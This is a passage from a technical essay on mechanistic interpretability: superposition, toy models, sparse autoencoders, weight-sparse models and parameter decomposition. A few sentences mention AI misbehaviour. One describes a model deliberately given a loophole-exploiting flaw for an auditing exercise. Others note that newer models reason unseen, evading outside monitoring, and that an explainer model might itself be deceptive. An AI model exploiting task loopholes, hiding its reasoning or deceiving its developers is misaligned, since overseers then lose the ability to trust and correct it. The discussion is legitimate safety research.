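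Errors also accumulate. If an explanation depends on 20 descriptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Some explanations can survive a few mistakes, however. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone who misread one neuron might still get the right idea from the others.

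Combining the pieces could also go wrong for the reason that worried Christiano about factored cognition. Nobody can read 1.6 million descriptions, so someone or something would have to summarise them and summarise the summaries. A pattern visible only across thousands of neurons could be lost in the first summaries, because each neuron looks unremarkable by itself.

The best evidence for premise 5 would be a case in which people used explanations of the pieces to learn something new about the whole model. Amodei describes a similar experiment, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw, and they could find it without understanding the rest of the model.

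### Whether decomposition decides the matter

Decomposition is not enough to automate interpretability, because premise 5 could be false even if all the earlier premises were true. It is less obvious whether decomposition is necessary.

One argument that small pieces are necessary for automating interpretability is that people teach a machine to do a job by showing it examples of the job done well or by judging its attempts. They can do neither if no part of a network is small enough for a person to understand. One could also argue that interpretability without human understanding is a contradiction in terms. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* calls the effort to understand a network "inherently human-centric", because people should end up understanding the network better, whatever tools researchers use.

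But a machine can learn a task that no person can do if something else supplies the right answers. A reader commenting on Christiano's post gave an example from biology. Researchers trained a network to identify a brain cell's neurotransmitter from electron microscope images, which people don't know how to do by looking. They then had to develop special techniques to try to find out which features of the images the network was using.

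Interpretability researchers can test an explainer's predictions on the network under study. If the explainer predicts what will happen when a particular set of 5,000 neurons is ablated, researchers can ablate them and compare the result with the prediction. They don't need to understand the explainer's reasoning to score it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises the possibility that networks learn abstractions so alien that natural language can't describe them at all. An explainer trained to make such predictions might still learn to work with those abstractions.

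People can also study a model without dividing it into pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that interpretability agents can work from a model's behaviour alone, and that current tools for looking inside a model have not clearly helped them. Its example is activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles don't depend on small pieces either, so the lack of clear benefit from them is weak evidence about whether small pieces would help.

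Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, whose main goal had been to understand models fully by decomposing them, now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, as well as research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that safety work has become more urgent. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside.

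Neither change shows that decomposition is impossible, or that the teams could fully understand a model without it. But both teams evidently think they can do useful work before anyone settles the question.

If machines can understand networks that people can't, people have to decide whether to trust the machines. Suppose an explainer has correctly predicted the effects of 10,000 ablations, and it now reports that a new model has no intention of deceiving its developers. Its record is good evidence that it can predict ablations but much weaker evidence that it can detect deception, because the developers may have few confirmed cases of deception to test it on and can't safely wait to find out whether it was right. The explainer might also be systematically mistaken, or be deceptive itself.

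If a network divided into pieces small enough for a person to understand, a developer who doubted the machine's report could ask which pieces it relied on and check some of them by hand. Otherwise, the developer could ask a second machine to check the report, but would then need a reason to trust the second machine.

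## Why a network might spread its concepts across many neurons

According to premise 1, what matters in a network divides into pieces a person can understand. There are good reasons to expect that these pieces are not individual neurons, though neurons are the obvious candidates. Some of these reasons predate language models by decades.

In the 1980s, most AI researchers modelled thinking with programs that manipulate symbols, where one symbol might stand for "dog", while connectionists used networks of simple units. In "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the connectionist Paul Smolensky proposed that a network's state might make more sense along axes that don't line up with single neurons. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he called the activity of one unit a "subsymbol". He argued that where a traditional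 program uses one symbol, a connectionist network typically uses many subsymbols, each finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a simple network that looks complicated only because of the choice of axes. It has two inputs and two hidden units. Neither unit stores a single input, but after a rotation of 20 degrees, each new axis matches one input exactly. As a made-up example, suppose input A adds (0.94, 0.34) to the two units and input B adds (−0.34, 0.94). When both are present, the units read (0.60, 1.28), and neither number means much by itself. Along A's axis, though, the reading is 0.94 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 1.28, or about 1, which is the value of A.

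### Cats, cars and dogs

Olah and colleagues thought the typical neuron in InceptionV1 was understandable, but they also found neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things, including one that responded to both cats and cars. When they generated images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share.

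Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for such mixtures in one circuit. In the layer after the car detector built from windows and wheels, the network seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector, they concluded that the mixing served a purpose. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can tell from the pattern of activations which one is present, and the network needs fewer neurons. They called this superposition. It was the only such circuit they presented, and Cammarata, who found it with Olah, now thinks they misread it.

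### A model with known features

It is hard to test for superposition in a real network because nobody knows what its features are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by making up the features themselves. Their input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to compress this list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the original:

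h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b is a list of adjustable numbers, called biases, added to the results. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much an error on that feature counts.

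The simplest interesting case has two features and only one hidden number. The model could use the number for one feature and ignore the other. Or it could store both by setting W to (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is active, h is positive, and the ReLU recovers x₁ exactly while setting the other output to zero. If only feature 2 is active, h is negative, and the model recovers x₂ in the same way. If both are active, they partly cancel, and both outputs are wrong.

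Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose the two features are equally important. If the model ignores one feature and always guesses its average value, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both with no bias, the average loss is p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16. In Elhage and colleagues' trained models, the switch between strategies was abrupt.

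The ReLU is essential because, without it, the model would also output a large negative value for feature 2 whenever feature 1 was active alone. A purely linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained models to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the model kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

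In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If each direction is a vector of length 1, fully activating feature 1 produces a reading of 1 for itself, cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 for the remaining two. These unwanted readings are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the others. But the bias also lowers feature 1's own reading to 0.69, so the vectors have to be longer to make up for it. With vectors of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the outputs are as follows, with the features numbered in order around the pentagon:

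| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fully | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, at half strength | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, fully | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, fully | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias removes all interference when only one feature is active, though weak activations come out too low. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the model's output misses both and includes feature 2, which isn't active.

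Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% if each is active on one input in ten, and to 0.1% if each is active on one in a hundred.

### Why large spaces have so much room

The features in a pentagon interfere with each other a lot because they share only two dimensions. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d.

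The overlap between two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is a sum of d small products. About half of the products are negative, so they mostly cancel, and the typical overlap is only about 1/√d. In a layer with 12,288 neurons, like those of Qwen3-8B, that is about 0.009. The chance that a random pair overlaps by more than ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Someone could therefore draw about 20 trillion random directions there before expecting one pair to be more than six degrees from perpendicular.

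A network could not use them all at the same time. If k features are active, their small overlaps with another direction add up to roughly √(k/d). With 100 active features in this layer, the interference would be about 0.09, but with 3,000 it would be about 0.5, half the size of a real signal. So the main limit is on how many features are active together, and the total number matters much less. Mathematicians who work on compressed sensing study the same problem when they ask whether a long list that is mostly zeros can be recovered from a much shorter one.

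The toy models packed features much less tightly than this. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and similar shapes. The tightest shape Elhage and colleagues identified fits eight features into three dimensions. At that density, 30 dimensions would hold 80 of the 400 features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model, calls this partial representation, because features overlap but the model still drops some. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly a quirk of their setup.

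They had a better reason to expect superposition in real language models. These models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Such people presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens, so a neuron reserved for one of them would almost never activate.

### From dimensions to neurons

The pentagon can't explain the cat-and-car neuron, because the hidden numbers in the pentagon model aren't really neurons. Researchers could rotate those numbers freely, just as they could rotate the residual stream.

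Elhage and colleagues therefore built another toy model with a ReLU on its hidden layer and trained it to compute the absolute value of each feature. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They gave the model 100 features and 40 neurons. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, many neurons handled several, and the model computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. So a network can use superposition to calculate with features as well as to store information between steps.

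At intermediate sparsities, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many other neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more minor features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would seem to be for a single feature, while its weaker activations would be for a mixture. The Titanic neuron partly fits this description, but its weaker activations are for related things, whereas the toy model's minor features had no meaning that could relate them to the main one.

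The toy models also suggest which features share dimensions. Where possible, a model used perpendicular directions for features that occur together, and it tended to use opposite directions for features that never do. The statistics of the data explain why two such features share a dimension, but a person who looked only at their meanings might see no reason for it.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because such models already save computation by leaving most neurons unused. In Cammarata's rough audits, neurons in these models looked about as easy to understand as neurons in ordinary models. That doesn't support the prediction, but it isn't a direct test, because the audits didn't measure how many features overlapped.

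### Three different claims

People often treat the following claims as one:

- Concepts are distributed, so that each is a pattern over many neurons.
- The network represents more concepts than it has neurons.
- The network packs unrelated concepts together arbitrarily.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates some of these ideas using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network has to represent four colours and four shapes. As with the SAE lists of nine and six features, it could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. Olah calls the second option composition, and it is often what machine-learning researchers mean by a distributed representation. It makes the network easier to understand because a person has to learn eight meanings instead of 16.

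If concepts are distributed across neurons, people may only need to study different units. They can study colours and shapes instead of coloured shapes, or rotated axes instead of single neurons. Finding the right axes can be difficult, but once people find them, they can study the concepts one at a time.

When a network has more concepts than neurons, researchers also need units other than neurons, but these are harder to find. Without superposition, a researcher could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next. When directions overlap, removing one also removes parts of others, and each feature's reading contains some interference. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find these directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives a reason to think this is feasible. Exactly recovering a sparse set of feature values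 from a smaller number of neuron activations is, in general, too hard for the network itself to do, so any feature that later layers use must be readable by simpler means.

If a network packed its concepts into neurons arbitrarily, a person couldn't understand it by reading one neuron at a time. Four neurons that are either on or off have 16 possible patterns, enough to give each coloured shape its own. If the patterns are assigned in an orderly way, two neurons give the colour and two give the shape. One neuron might fire for anything red or blue, which a person could learn. But if the patterns are assigned at random, each neuron fires for eight coloured shapes with nothing in common, and knowing seven of them wouldn't help anyone guess the eighth.

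Even then, a person could read the network by choosing different units, as long as each concept has its own direction. Someone who knows the pentagon's five directions can read it easily. In the random four-neuron code, most colours and shapes have no direction of their own, so only the complete pattern has a meaning. A person could memorise 16 patterns, but not the patterns of a layer with thousands of neurons, so nobody could read a network that worked this way throughout.

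Language models probably can't pack all of their concepts this densely, because they have to keep track of many things at once, such as the topic, language and grammar of a sentence. The four-neuron code can represent only one object at a time, since activating the patterns for a red circle and a blue square together would give a pattern that means something else. Olah points out that m on-or-off neurons can store exponentially many items if the items never combine, but only m features if every combination has to be possible.

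Neurons can also have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. When Bricken and colleagues trained models in ways that ruled out superposition, they still got polysemantic neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show superposition, and removing superposition may not be enough to give each neuron a single meaning.

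### The early scores

In 2023, two measurements suggested that the neurons of language models were nearly hopeless as pieces a person can understand. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send) and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on an interpretability scale that went up to 14. Cammarata explains that a 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

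The other measurement came from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. About 5,200 of them, or 1.7%, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Researchers have since contested both results, and Cammarata now contests even the OpenAI one, arguing that better tools and newer models give very different results. A low score could mean that a neuron responds to unrelated things, or that the person or model describing it missed what it does. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions without the methods researchers have developed since. The one-layer model may also have been a poor guide to larger ones. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, sharing should be most common in a model that has only 512 of them to handle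 citations, dialogue, web traffic and Korean.

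## Looking for better units than neurons

Superposition and the low scores of 2023 gave researchers reasons to look for units other than neurons. Some researchers rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features. Others divide up the model's weights or train new networks to be easier to read.

### Rewriting activations as a sum of features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns the layer's activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations, f. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

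f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x′ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x′ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus the bias b. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases b and c to minimise

L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ determines how heavily. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions long and the feature activations small.

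Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers but represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that an SAE has found these directions, that its encoder measures how far x points along each one, that the biases are zero, and that λ is 0.1. The table compares ways to describe two inputs:

| Layer's activations | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
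|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (2, 0) | 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| (1.5, 0.87) | 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both descriptions of (2, 0) rebuild it perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for the one with a single active feature, which is what this encoder outputs. The other input contains feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. The last row describes it correctly, but the encoder outputs the row above because feature 1 cancels the reading for feature 2. The penalty also tends to make SAEs understate the strength of their features, because outputting 1.95 instead of 2 for feature 1 on the first input would lower the loss slightly. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest feature activations.

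Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model, which had 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team mainly studied one with 4,096. In the same blind rating where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, the median feature scored 12. In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge.

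### What the features leave out

A list of features with good descriptions can still miss much of what a layer does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an SAE with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. The loss may not have risen by much, since loss falls mostly early in training. But the remaining 90% of training presumably taught GPT-4 many of the abilities people most want to understand.

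Longer lists reduce the error, but features then split, as in the example of colours and shapes. In the extreme, a method like this could give every piece of training text its own feature, which would rebuild the activations perfectly without explaining how the network computes them.

An SAE can also rebuild activations fairly well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time from a known list of 3,200. They set each SAE to the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.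 When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder still, because real features are correlated. But packing the features into only 100 dimensions made their test unusually hard in another way. With 20 active at once, the interference is about √(20/100), or 0.45 times the strength of a real signal. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, it would be much lower. The test shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the right features, but the 7–9% is a poor estimate of how many it finds in a language model.

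SAEs have also done badly at practical tasks. In 2025, Wu and colleagues used their benchmark AxBench to show that prompting a model changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting SAE features. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples. However, a probe can only find concepts that researchers already have examples of. SAEs need no labels, so they could still help find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

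### Good scores on random networks

SAE features can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size. They trained SAEs on the original and random networks, then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. They scored each description by how well the language model could use it to recognise the tokens on which the feature was active.

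The random networks' features often scored about as well as the real ones', especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. The gap between real and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores distinguished their trained one-layer model from a random one.

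A likely reason is that a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input. If the word "serendipitous" always starts with the same embedding, it produces a recognisable pattern in later layers that an SAE can find. The description "fires on 'serendipitous'" would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for this. The random networks' features tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while the trained networks' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the SAEs found something that training had added, but the standard scores didn't measure it.

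Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on real language models. They started each SAE feature in a random direction and kept it within about 37 degrees of that direction during training. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also matched normal SAEs at changing one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

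This is less damning than it sounds, because SAEs can still learn a lot when their directions move only 37 degrees. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main model tested, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.02 with any given feature. Moving it 37 degrees towards the feature can raise the overlap to 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the SAEs explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% when the directions could move, and were worse at changing facts. In at least one setting, though, they were just as good at providing a single feature that predicts a concept such as a text's language or topic. With 73,728 features to choose from, one may predict the concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are evidence against the current tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

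### Curves in place of straight lines

Some researchers at Goodfire think SAEs often fail because they look for straight directions where networks use curves, such as the circle of weekdays. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B also represents ages, temperatures and years along smooth curves, and colours on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. They call such shapes manifolds.

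An SAE could represent a curve with a small group of features that together span the space containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. SAEs trained on Llama mostly did something in between, with many overlapping and partly redundant features. When representing calendar years, most had some features that fired every ten years, for a particular last digit, and others that fired for a particular decade. The decade and last digit together specify a year, but someone who looked at one feature alone would not see that the model has a timeline.

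In a worse case, the separate descriptions hide what the features have in common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve, and none of their labels mentions rhyme. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", names beginning with "Sor-", the parties in legal opinions, and the sides of triangles.

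A network may not use a shape that appears in a plot of its activations, so researchers need to test this by changing the activations. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car rolling in a valley, and found that the car's possible positions lay along a curve in the model's activations. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump to an unrelated place.

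The evidence from language is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from Wednesday towards Thursday and saw the model's answers change smoothly. But that could also happen if the model represented the seven days separately and the researchers were gradually replacing one with the next. Gupta and colleagues found that a point halfway between two days did not represent a time between them, which fits this explanation better. Curves may still be the right description of quantities that are continuous, like a car's position.

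A whole curve, like the circle of weekdays, can be a piece that a person can understand. Such pieces are hard to find without knowing what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE features by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one that nobody had labelled, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the method a workaround because it depends on how well the SAE covered the shape.

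Bhalla and colleagues also use these curves to explain several objections to SAEs. If many sets of features can cover the same curve equally well, two SAEs will naturally learn different ones. If a feature covers only a short stretch, turning it up far enough will push the activation off the curve, which could explain why adjusting single features often works badly. These explanations are plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues did not show that they account for the poor results on practical tasks.

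### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can try to train a less tangled network instead of untangling an existing one. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. Sparsity also makes each of those numbers more likely to mean something on its own, because rotating the stream would make the weights no longer sparse.

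Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping good performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early MLP block, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or other single channels) and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the model, so a person might have been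 able to find the circuit without starting from the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, which suggests that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model failed as predicted, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that they had understood something about how the model works, because they predicted a mistake before seeing it.

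The sparse models were more interpretable, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think models like these are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, though they hope to reach GPT-3's level. Scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability was still difficult, and in the more complicated tasks some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other things.

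They also began to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with translators that convert between its activations and the ordinary model's. When they changed "double quotation mark" to "single quotation mark" in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

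Some single weights can be described too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to predict where the weight mattered. They counted the weight as interpretable if restoring it only where the program predicted repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%, and both results held reliably on new text. About 15% and 10% of nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training makes a much larger share of weights interpretable by this test, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail it.

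### Circuits that pruning creates

The model may not always use the small circuits that pruning finds. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on models trained on simple stories, then used the same pruning method to look for a circuit that shouldn't exist. The made-up task was to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning left a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed this task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a circuit that chose the correct pronoun.

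Pruning can also change what the remaining parts do. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun matching the first name. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Pruning often left a circuit that used only this second rule. The full model can't have been relying on it, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender.

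Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a cause. Someone who can choose which parts of a large network to delete can get almost any result by choosing parts whose effects cancel in just the right way. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary parts to delete. If those parts really are unnecessary, the adversary's choice should make little difference.

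### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition builds this test into the search for pieces. It divides the weights of an ordinary trained network, which are the same on every input, rather than its activations. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number in a list and triples the second is the sum of a piece that only doubles the first and a piece that only triples the second. In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, much like a neuron without an activation function. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

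A matrix can be divided in endlessly many ways, so they look for pieces that meet four conditions:

- The pieces add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, partly or completely, leaves the output the same.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third condition rules out decompositions that work as lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate piece for each training text, made to produce the right output on that text alone. It would pass a test that switched on only the piece for the current text. It fails when the test can also switch on other pieces, because the pieces' effects then add up to the wrong output.

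Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered the expected two steps of induction in a toy transformer and found pieces for "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding. They trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs at each token, and tested its predictions with removals chosen partly at random and partly by an adversary.

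The model used about 10,000 pieces, and needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to words like "and" and "but". The method also works on attention, where SAEs and their relatives have struggled. Several heads in one layer attended to recent tokens, largely because of a single pair of pieces spread across those heads. Someone studying one head at a time would have found only part of this mechanism.

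The most interesting result is that the number of pieces barely changed when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many. Each time, the model used between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count. When they gave more room to transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate whole MLP blocks, the transcoders used nearly all of it. Leask and colleagues concluded that the number of features in an SAE is a subjective choice. The number of pieces in parameter decomposition seems to depend much more on the network itself.

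The decomposition is still far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that the second network marked as needed, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Some researchers describe a neuron's two poles separately because of the same problem.

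The third condition also holds only against a weak adversary. After searching for harmful removals for 20 steps, the adversary could change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, but after 320 steps it could change them by 40. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8, so removing some supposedly unnecessary pieces ruins the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. The model is also more than a hundred times smaller than Qwen3-8B.

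### Whether the units belong to the network

A method that produces pieces a person can understand supports premise 1 only if those pieces give information about the network, and some may be mostly artifacts of the method.

Bricken and colleagues introduced their features without taking a position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. They had found similar features in different models, which suggested that the features had some existence outside any one model. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs that work about equally well don't always contain the same features. If Bhalla and colleagues are right that this happens because there are many ways to cover the same curve, then the curve is part of the network, but which individual features cover it depends largely on the SAE.

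Replacing parts of a network with different components can also reproduce its behaviour through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose real circuit is known. The model computes its answer in several steps. Cross-layer transcoders have features that can write to several later layers at once, so they can replace those steps with a sum of single-step computations. The resulting explanation predicts the model's behaviour correctly but describes a computation the model doesn't perform.

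The neurons and connections in a weight-sparse model are certainly part of that model, but nobody wants to use such a model. We can learn about ordinary models from its circuits only if the two kinds of model work in similar ways. Both make the same bracket-counting mistake, which is some evidence that they do. Parameter decomposition more plausibly describes an ordinary network, because its pieces add up to the network's real weights and their number hardly depends on how many the researchers allow. But nobody has shown that it works on a large model, and its pieces don't yet reliably pass the test that would prove the other pieces unnecessary.

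As with the two ways of storing a date, more than one division could be useful, as long as it lets researchers correctly predict what the model will do in new situations. But the most common tests of SAE features check whether a description matches a feature's activations, and features from random networks can pass them. Neurons are not always understandable, but they are already part of the network, without a separate tool to create them. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do, so researchers may have given up on neurons too early.

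## Whether a single neuron has one job

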